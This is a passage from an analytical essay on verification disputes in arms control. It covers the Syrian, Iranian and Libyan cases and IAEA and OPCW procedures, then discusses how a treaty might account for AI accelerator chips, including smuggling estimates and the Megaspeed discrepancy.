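| Moved evidence | Two cylinders moved without permission | Possible through carelessness | 2021 |

Signs that Syria's declaration was false were visible before 2024. In 2014 and 2015, traces of sarin and VX appeared in samples from a military research centre that Syria had not linked to either agent. In 2016 Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's director-general, told members that new information from Syria often changed the earlier story or raised new questions, and that many of its explanations were not technically plausible. By the time of the sarin attacks, an outside observer could tell that the declaration was false without finding a hidden bomb.

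Syria's changing explanations deserve more weight than its missing records. An honest official with bad files may give more than one wrong answer, but each should fit more of the evidence than the last. Syria tended to revise its answers only enough to explain the latest laboratory result, which left the next result unexplained.

Russia disputes this reading. Its representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that the Secretariat had politicised the file and dragged it out for more than ten years to keep pressure on Syria, and that the outstanding issues could have been settled much earlier. The finds of May 2026 contradict this charge. Inspectors had suspected undeclared munitions, and they found some when a government finally let them look. Without those finds, the open issues might have been consistent with Russia's charge, since inspectors can always ask for one more document.

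The present government still shows several of the weaker signs. It has amended the declaration, cannot answer most of the old questions, and has also lost evidence. In January 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had already reported to the Secretariat. Syria told the OPCW that its army had opened an investigation and sent the preliminary findings, though the Secretariat was still waiting for the rest in May. The disappearance looks worse on paper than the case of the two cylinders from Douma, but no one has reported samples that contradict the new government's account of its own conduct, and inspectors left the country because of a war in a neighboring country.

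The two governments each had 19 unresolved issues but differed in access and laboratory results. Before 2024, neither access nor laboratory results could show where the hidden munitions were or how many there were, and the amount of agent that Syria kept back is still unknown.

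## From a question to a finding of violation

Technical staff drew up the list of Syria's open issues, but only a vote of governments could suspend or restore Syria's rights. The IAEA divides its work in much the same way. Inspectors can establish that a record and a measurement disagree, and by how much. Governments, which have allies and rivals to consider, decide whether the disagreement breaches a treaty. The steps in between determine how long a discrepancy is treated as a technical accounting question, and who hears about it.

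### Steps at the IAEA

Most discrepancies are resolved at the plant. An inspector who finds that two records don't match asks the operator to explain, and if the answer is unsatisfactory, the agency writes to the national authority. The standard safeguards agreement, which the agency published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, entitles it to ask a state to clarify any report the state has sent.

The IAEA defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency between the operator's records, the state's reports and what inspectors have seen. The 2001 edition of its glossary treated a discrepancy of one significant quantity or more as a possible anomaly. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, quote the 2022 definition of an anomaly, which covers an unusual condition that might result from diversion and any problem that "frustrates or restricts"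 the agency's ability to reach a conclusion. A locked door can therefore be an anomaly, as can a missing can of plutonium. The IAEA warns in the glossary's foreword that the glossary has no legal status, so only the agreements bind a state.

The agreement also requires a state to send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost more material than an agreed limit. The state must also send one if a building or container has changed unexpectedly in a way that could have let somebody remove material without permission, for example if a bomb has gone through the roof of a uranium store.

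If the agency considers a state's information and explanations inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, but the state has to agree to the wider access. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors can declare the step "essential and urgent" and call on the state to comply at once, even while they are still disputing the agreement. The agency has tried this against a reluctant government only once, in North Korea in 1993.

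The Board can then find that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The double negative is deliberate, since it lets the Board make the finding without accusing the state of taking anything or proving that it did. Before acting on the finding, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. The state cannot take a dispute over this finding to arbitration, as it can most other disputes over the agreement.

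Non-compliance is a separate finding under Article XII.C of the agency's statute. The Board must call on the state to remedy the non-compliance, and must report the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The article gives no deadline for the report. The Board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005 but did not report the case until February 2006.

| Step | Who acts | What the public usually learns |
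|---|---|---|
| Question or discrepancy | Inspectors, the operator and the national authority | Nothing |
| Anomaly | The IAEA's staff | Rarely anything |
| Special report | The state | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it |
| Special inspection | The director general asks and the state responds | Little, unless the state refuses |
| Finding that the agency cannot verify non-diversion | The Board, by vote | The decision and the vote |
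| Finding of non-compliance | The Board, by vote | The decision and the vote |
| Report to the Security Council | The Board | The decision, and often a public debate |
| Sanctions | The Security Council, where five states have a veto | The full resolution |

Cases do not always follow these steps in order. The Board can skip the special inspection, as it did with Syria's undeclared nuclear reactor in 2011, and it can make both findings on the same day.

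The Board also has a lot of discretion. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated a little plutonium in 1982. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. Earlier that year it had found Libya non-compliant over a secret weapons programme, but it reported the case to the Security Council for information only, because Libya had offered to give up the programme. In both cases the Board weighed the state's cooperation as well as the breach. That was sensible, though a government with fewer allies might doubt that it would be treated the same way as South Korea.

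### Deadlines and challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has clearer deadlines. Article IX urges members to settle doubts among themselves first. A member that receives a request for clarification must answer as soon as possible and within ten days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the requesting member can go to the OPCW's Executive Council, which forwards the request within 24 hours, and the other member has another ten days to answer. The Council can also ask the director-general to set up a group of experts. If the doubt remains 60 days after the request reached the Council, the requesting member can ask for a special session of all member states.

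A country must reply by the deadline, but its reply may not be useful. In October 2021, 45 countries used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within two days, mostly by asking some of those countries questions of its own.

Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It then has up to 108 hours to let inspectors inside the site. That is long enough to move a few dozen shells, so inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles while they wait. The state can also cover equipment unrelated to chemical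 weapons.

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. If inspectors found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and might face a retaliatory request. An incident in 1993 illustrates the risk of embarrassment. The United States publicly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks at sea, the ship docked in Saudi Arabia, where a search found none. China demanded an apology but did not get one.

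Syria kept undeclared munitions for more than a decade despite the threat of a challenge inspection, which counts against supporters' argument that the threat deters cheating even if nobody uses it. Each year without a request also makes the first one look more like an accusation. Governments would now find these inspections easier to accept if members had agreed at the outset to hold a few, chosen by lot.

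### Private commissions between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union had no inspectorate to handle their doubts about each other's compliance. In 1972, alongside their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences, they set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a small group of officials and officers who met in Geneva. Its proceedings were private, and neither side could publish them without the other's consent.

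The commission could settle an innocent shortfall without a scandal. The Soviet Union had to dismantle old missile launchers as new submarines entered service, and in early 1976 it admitted in the commission that it was behind schedule on about 40 of them. It agreed to finish by June and to hold back the submarines' sea trials until it had. The Soviet Union also complained that shelters over American missile silos hid the silos from satellites, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

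The method did much worse with a deliberate violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the missile defence treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union said in the commission that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States made its charge public in January 1984, but Moscow kept to this explanation until October 1989, when its foreign minister admitted the violation. A new leadership with other priorities changed the Soviet position, which neither private talks nor publicity had shifted in six years.

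Later treaties had similar bodies, such as the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In one of the two countries' longest disputes, the United States had converted 56 submarine missile tubes and 41 bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and had removed them from its total. Russia said it could not confirm that the conversions were irreversible. It made the complaint public in 2018, and the two sides had not settled it when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Neither side doubted the number of tubes and bombers, so another count would not have helped.

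### Uranium metal at a Tehran laboratory

The 19.8 kg discrepancy that inspectors found in 2011 at Iran's Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories was never cleanly resolved. In September 2020, inspectors made extra checks there over a more serious question. The IAEA was trying to trace a uranium metal disc like those workers had once produced at the laboratories, and it believed the disc had gone to Lavisan-Shian, a former military research site in Tehran that Iran had never declared (IAEA, 2022).

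The agency set out its findings in a May 2025 assessment, which *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) summarises. In 2003, workers at Lavisan-Shian drilled natural uranium at least twice to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. The metal came from about 10 kg that the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories had produced and Iran had not declared. Iran had falsely reported sending some of the uranium to a conversion plant at Isfahan. The agency could not tell whether the uranium was still missing, had gone into other experiments or had been mixed with declared stock.

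If the uranium is mixed with declared stock, weighing cannot isolate it. The amount was a thousandth of a significant quantity, which is 10 tonnes for natural uranium. As with the 19.8 kg, the amount mattered less than what Iran might have done with the material.

The agency's wording lets it close a file without clearing the state. It called its questions about Lavisan-Shian and Marivan, an explosives testing site, "no longer outstanding", but explained that this did not mean they were "resolved". Inspectors had stopped expecting further answers but had not accepted the ones they had. A government can still easily present the phrase as an acquittal.

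Iran replied to the assessment that its security services had found new signs of sabotage at the contaminated sites. Sabotage might explain stray uranium particles, but not why Iran razed the support buildings at Marivan after the agency first asked to visit. Iran also argued that the agency was reopening an inquiry into past weapons work that it had closed in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls this unconvincing, because the agency must still account for nuclear material however old the episode is. That is right, since Iran must declare the uranium today if it still exists.

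On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over its failure to cooperate on undeclared material. The UK government (2026), speaking also for France, Germany and the United States, said the concerns had by then been outstanding for more than six years.

### Iran's enriched uranium after the bombing

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Until then, inspectors had kept good track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by the director general dated 4 June, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing started. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

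The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had decided to withdraw its staff by the end of June. It lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits showing that nobody has moved or altered an item since inspectors last verified it. Inspectors should normally check uranium of this kind every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months.

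The bombing interrupted the record, but Iran has prolonged the gap. In July 2025 it passed a law suspending cooperation. In September its foreign minister and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. The agency then reminded Iran that it owed a special report on the bombed plants and their uranium, but had not received one when the Board adopted a critical resolution on 20 November. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to check the contents, and Iran replied that the site had been illegally attacked. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February.

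Iran says that normal inspections are "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while it is under threat. The argument has some merit for collapsed tunnels, and a government at war has reason to worry that an inventory of its uranium will be used to choose targets. It is weaker for plants that were not bombed. The agency counts 13 declared facilities that escaped the June 2025 attacks, but inspectors could visit only those at the Bushehr power station during the months covered by its June 2026 report. Iran could also have sent the missing special report without admitting anybody.

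Iran's account of the sequence is also wrong. A foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) blamed the alleged non-compliance on the attacks, but the Board had found non-compliance, and that it could not verify non-diversion, the day before the attacks began.

A year later the Board repeated both. The IAEA's resolution of 10 June 2026 also recalls that in its annual conclusions for 2025 the agency could not reach any conclusion about the uranium it had been unable to check. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), it did so because Iran had failed to cooperate over the old uranium traces. The case before the Council therefore rested formally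 on a few kilograms of uranium from around 2003, although the uranium the agency could not check was enough for ten bombs.

Little has followed from the referral. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any sanctions, and the Council was unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). After the previous referral, in 2006, the Council first ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and then imposed sanctions. This time the Council met on 27 October, and Russia disputed the meeting's legality, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from Iran's state-run Press TV. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also complained about an American reward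 of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

The agency is also concerned about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing started. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Recovering all of the 440.9 kg would not settle these questions.

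A complete recovery is also unlikely. The uranium was in a compound that turns to gas when warmed and reacts with damp air, so a ruptured cylinder could have lost its contents. If inspectors find nine-tenths of the stock, about 26 kg of uranium-235 will still be missing, just over one significant quantity. Inspectors could account for intact cylinders by their original numbers and seals. For the rest, they would have to estimate how much had leaked, much as UNMOVIC had to with the VX that Iraq poured into the ground. Unlike UNMOVIC, they know almost exactly how much there was to begin with.

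### Ten drums in Libya

On 14 March 2023, IAEA inspectors visited a remote site in Libya outside the government's control and found that ten drums, holding about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium concentrate, were not where Libya had declared them to be. The inspectors had tried to go the year before, but Fox News reports that poor security forced a postponement. The IAEA told its members about the missing uranium in a confidential statement on 15 March, and Reuters immediately reported the contents in a story that Arab News carried as *Tons of uranium missing from Libyan site, IAEA tells member states* (2023).

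Within about a day, the armed forces that controlled the area announced that they had found the drums nearby. On 24 March, ten days after the affair began, the agency told members that most of the uranium was at the site after all, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-IAEA confirms almost all missing uranium in Libya now accounted for* (2023).

Several things made this gap easy to close. Ten drums are easy to count. The amount was about a quarter of a significant quantity, and natural uranium needs long and difficult processing before it can be used in a weapon. Nobody in Libya gained by keeping the drums hidden once the world was looking for them. It also helped that the agency stated what inspectors had expected to find and what was absent, and said it would investigate how the drums had left, without suggesting who had taken them. The headlines were about missing uranium, but no government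 had made an accusation against another that it would later have to withdraw.

### Time against pressure

Private handling gives an honest state time to search its records and spares inspectors from defending every query in public, but it also gives a dishonest state time. The case of the Soviet launchers shows the benefit, and the six years of questions to Iran show the drawback. At Tokai, PNC refused to open its gloveboxes until a campaign group exposed the dispute. Private questions can even help a state prepare its answers. Albright and colleagues report that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask.

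Publicity gave Japan and the Libyan forces a reason to act quickly, because they had material they could present and looked better for presenting it. Iran could not resolve its case so easily, because full answers about Lavisan-Shian might have confirmed that it once worked on a bomb. Iran abandoned the Cairo agreement on the day of the Board's resolution, which supports the warning that public censure hardens positions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because Iran had already gone ten weeks without sending the report it had promised in Cairo. North Korea also responded to a public demand by announcing that it would leave the treaty, but earlier private requests had failed.

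A better arrangement would keep the matter private for a fixed period, say 90 days. The inspectorate would then publish the size of the gap, the explanations it had received and the access it had asked for, without giving a verdict. Only a state that had opened its sites could have an extension, which would protect a small national office with one overworked official.

Governments would object that publishing any figure starts a scandal, as the 69 kg of plutonium at Tokai did. But in prominent cases the reports already leak. Reuters and the Associated Press both quoted the agency's latest confidential report on Iran on the day it went to members. A scheduled release would at least give the figure with its margin of error, which leaked accounts often omit.

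Deadlines can ensure that a dispute reaches a decision-making body while the evidence is still fresh, but they cannot help after that if one state can block everything there. Syria's nuclear case shows how long a dispute can last. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Syria did not remedy its failure to declare the reactor until a new government filed the missing accounts, some 15 years after the Board's finding.

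### Who decides what is adequate

Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, argues that technical capability alone never determines how much verification is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains her argument with an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a technical result. The treaty the two countries signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

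Science still limits the choice, because detectors have measurable thresholds and evasion costs money and risks exposure. Within those limits, Gallagher argues, people choose the assumptions that suit them. For example, a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy and said that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity unnoticed. Both sides made real technical points, but neither position followed from the physics alone.

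A statistician can calculate how often a theft of a given size will go undetected in a plant's accounts. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how much one trusts the state, what else inspectors can see and what would happen if they were wrong. The agency's experts made this judgement when they set the 1977 detection goals, and the Security Council made it by default when it never told Iraq how large a remainder it would accept.

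Daley adds that better monitoring does not necessarily bring agreement closer. The access that reassures one side can expose the other side's secrets, so the inspected state restricts it. The restrictions leave doubts, and domestic opponents of the agreement use them to demand more access. Daley is writing about limits on AI, but Iran's complaints about confidentiality follow the same pattern.

One reply to Gallagher is that her argument gives every accused government an excuse. Russia, China and Iran said in September 2026 that the referral risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". The Board's vote was political, as every such vote is, and the South Korean case shows that the Board does not treat all states alike. But politics did not create the facts behind the vote, and even Iran does not claim that inspectors have seen the 440.9 kg since June 2025. Governments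 can reasonably disagree about how to respond, and their argument would be fairer if they had agreed beforehand how long a stock may go unseen by inspectors.

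## What an account of AI accelerators would contain

A treaty requires Iran to show inspectors its enriched uranium, but no treaty requires governments to declare AI accelerators or show them to inspectors, and no international body counts these chips. An account would have to draw on researchers' proposals, American export controls, and the private records of the companies that make, sell and run the chips.

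### The chip balance

The calculation would resemble a nuclear material balance:

opening stock + made + imported − exported − certified destroyed − closing count = unaccounted for

Suppose a state opens the year with 1,000,000 accelerators, makes none, imports 400,000, exports 50,000 and has certificates showing that 10,000 were destroyed. It should hold 1,340,000. If inspectors find 1,336,500, then 3,500 are unaccounted for. At a plutonium plant, a gap of about a quarter of one per cent could easily be measurement error, but inspectors count accelerators instead of weighing them.

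The factory burns a unique identifier into each accelerator die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, so inspectors can compare lists as well as totals. Lists matter because errors can cancel in a total. The shortfall of 3,500 might consist of 5,000 chips that are in the books but not in the buildings, offset by 1,500 that are in the buildings but not in the books. The unexpected 1,500 would show that the state's records of what it received are incomplete, which inspectors could not learn from the total alone.

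Inspectors could check a sample of the identifiers. By the sampling formula the IAEA uses for nuclear items, if 1,000 of the 100,000 chips on a list were missing, checking about 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the missing chips. If only ten were missing, inspectors would have to check about 26,000 for the same chance.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that includes a timetable for such an account. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give states 120 days to submit a register of their chips and require them to renew it every 90 days. It would also ban any concentration of more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their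 equivalent, outside monitored facilities. A state joining nuclear safeguards has only about a month to file its first report, but its nuclear material is usually at a few known sites, while its accelerators may belong to hundreds of companies. The longer period also gives a dishonest state more time to move chips before counting begins.

| Entry | Best existing record | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|
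| Opening stock | Sales records and owners' asset lists | Old sales, resale and smuggling |
| Made | Records of the chip factory and packaging plant | Dies that fail after their first test |
| Imported and exported | Customs and shipping papers | Servers entered as chips; false papers |
| Certified destroyed | None yet | Broken chips that somebody later repairs |
| Closing count | Identifiers read on site | Chips in transit, in crates or switched off |

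### How uncertainty returns

The same hardware can produce several correct counts. A GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation contains two large dies, and a common type of rack holds 72 of these GPUs. The chip factory would record that rack as 144 dies, the data centre as 72 GPUs and a customs officer perhaps as one rack. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* mentions charges involving 917 smuggled servers. Those servers would contain 7,336 chips if each held eight, or 3,668 if each held four.

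Converting chips into H100-equivalents can also create discrepancies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI computing, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If the parties to a treaty later revised that factor from 2.3 to 2.2, the recorded total would fall by 100,000 H100-equivalents even though no chips had moved. Epoch AI also cautions that different chips have different strengths and weaknesses, which a single number cannot capture. A register should therefore list chips by model and convert them only in the summary.

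Repairs would create mismatches between the lists and the chips on site, even when the totals agree. When an operator returns a faulty accelerator to the manufacturer and receives a replacement with a different identifier, one listed identifier will be missing and an unlisted one will be present. If the manufacturer repairs the old chip and ships it to a customer in another country, it will appear in that country's count. Unless both governments record the move as an export and an import, it will look like a small diversion. Resale can cause similar mismatches, because the manufacturer's records may still name the first buyer.

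Sellers also record a sale when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may then take weeks or months to reach a working data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia alone held $21 billion of unsold or undelivered stock at the end of 2025, about 30 per cent of a quarter's sales. With a 90-day register, a large share of each quarter's new chips could be in crates on the day of the count.

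The parties to a treaty would also have to decide whose account should include a rented chip. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, but OpenAI owned very little of that hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), partly because it includes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. A count by location would be easier to verify than a count by user, since inspectors can visit a building but cannot tell from the visit who is using the chips.

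### Broken chips

Accelerators fail, and operators seldom publish how many they scrap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Meta traced 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. If Meta had replaced a GPU after each of those 220 faults, it would have been replacing about 9 per cent of its GPUs a year. The true replacement rate must be lower, since many faults clear when staff restart the machine, but Meta's figures do not show how much lower.

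Retirement is just as poorly documented. To estimate how many GPUs CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, has, Epoch AI had to assume that the company retired about half of its 17,000 older GPUs during 2023. Ordinary theft, such as the theft of a lorry-load of servers on the way to a data centre, would be a further loss, which neither Epoch AI's totals nor the smuggling estimates list separately.

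A state could easily use this uncertainty to hide cheating. Suppose a state has a million accelerators and 1 per cent of them actually fail each year. If the state reported 2 per cent, it could move 10,000 working chips to a secret site and write them off as scrap. Inspectors who knew only that the true rate was below 9 per cent would have no grounds for objecting.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues at MIRI closes this gap by counting a broken chip as working until somebody certifies its destruction. The operator must keep the chip until an inspector has read its identifier and watched the operator destroy it. Iraq destroyed weapons without witnesses in 1991 and then spent 12 years unable to prove it. Under the draft treaty, a state that scrapped chips this way would still have them on its books as missing, even if it had acted honestly.

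The rule also reflects the fact that broken accelerators can still be useful. Reuters reported in 2025 that small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia accelerators that the United States had banned from sale to China. A chip with failed memory may still have a working die, which a skilled workshop can mount on a new board.

The main drawback of keeping dead accelerators until inspectors can witness their destruction is storage. If 1 per cent failed each year, a state with a million accelerators would accumulate 10,000 dead ones a year, and each store would need seals or guards because it would be a target for theft. Manufacturers would also want faulty chips back to honour warranties, so the rule would have to allow returns as recorded transfers. A data-centre fire would be harder to handle because it could make the chips' identifiers unreadable. Inspectors could then count the burnt packages,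 much as they count empty shells at a chemical weapons plant. The rule is still worthwhile, because witnessing a destruction takes minutes and a missing certificate can prolong a dispute for years.

### Smuggling

Some gaps will not be innocent. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied them anyway. One company, Hao Global, diverted 1,776 H100s, which are believed to have reached China, according to its plea deal. In the largest case, the Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. About $510 million of them arrived in April and May 2025, according to the indictment.

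Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, across a dozen such cases by the end of 2025. The cases involving the companies Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power, and the allegations in both remain unproven in court.

To estimate how many chips have been smuggled, Epoch AI discounts allegations that may be false and then allows for smuggling that nobody has noticed. It assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of them, but that the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. A detection rate of 10 per cent would mean ten smuggled chips for each one detected, and a rate of 80 per cent would mean 1.25. Epoch AI based the range partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chips. It therefore made a separate estimate from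 the Chinese side, multiplying the number of illicit sellers by the volume each one handles, and combined the two estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

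The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the figure for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. The evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called the sellers' figures patchy and probably unreliable.

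In a working system of national accounts, a smuggled chip would cause two discrepancies. It would be missing from the country it left and unexpected in the country it entered. Matching the chip's identifier across the two countries' lists would connect them. Manufacturers can already do this kind of matching on a small scale. In November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced a system with 72 Blackwell chips, found in Shanghai, to a customer in Malaysia, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026).

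### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

The chip balance of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, does not close. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000, or 37 per cent of the imports, is far too large to blame on broken chips.

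Other innocent explanations are possible. The import figure counts GPUs, while the site figure is converted from counts of servers and racks, so the two may not match exactly. Some chips may have been in storage, on their way to a data centre or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). But Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections and has hired a law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Malaysia's trade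 ministry is investigating with customs whether Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix, re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The United States has since put SpeedMatrix on a trade blacklist, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

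Two Chinese firms also installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). This strengthens the suspicion but does not show that those chips were among the missing 50,000.

The census could settle the matter if the law firm reads the identifiers inside the chips and compares them with Nvidia's shipping lists. Counting labels would not be enough. Allen, a policy researcher, told a congressional committee about a press investigation in which smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto labels for other machines.

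### The public baseline

A treaty's opening stock of chips would need an independent check, and Epoch AI's estimates are the best public starting point. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use them in *How to Catch a GPU* to examine how much hardware a state could hide. They give a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, based on data through the end of 2025. This figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, because ChinaTalk gives Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips must be smaller, since one recent chip can count as more than two H100s.

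| Epoch AI's estimate | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier chips | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 | 17% |
| In data centres that Epoch AI has located | about 3.0 | 15% |

Epoch AI can name the owner of most of the chips, but it has located only about one in seven. Ownership is easier to trace because it is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

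Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million with more effort, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They use this figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. It is an order-of-magnitude guess, though it is consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. It does not establish how many missing chips a treaty could tolerate.

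The baseline has also contained innocent discrepancies. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that its researchers counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice until April 2026, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. This error was as large as the whole stock that Koopmanschap and Barten consider untraceable. In its write-up on CoreWeave, Epoch AI also gives the total of 249,000, 247,000 and 79,000 GPUs as about 520,000, when it is 575,000. The 79,000 may be H100-equivalents rather than GPUs, because adding it to the 781,000 H100-equivalents that CoreWeave had deployed gives 860,000, close to the published total of 852,000.

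The estimates also start only in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other makers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. They add up sales without subtracting most of the chips that have since failed, and they do not show which countries the chips are in. They are also already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so the stock at the end of 2026 must be much larger than 20 million.

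Satellites and electricity records can help to check a state's declaration, but only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 would fit in a shipping container. If a state actively hid its chips, nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

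### Securing the factory's records

The strongest check on the opening stock would be a list of every chip ever made. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all advanced AI chips, probably has most of this list. When it tests a wafer, it burns an identifier into fuses on each die, typically recording the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read the identifier through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip. A forger could corrupt the identifier by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would require cutting open the package and rebuilding the circuit with specialised equipment.

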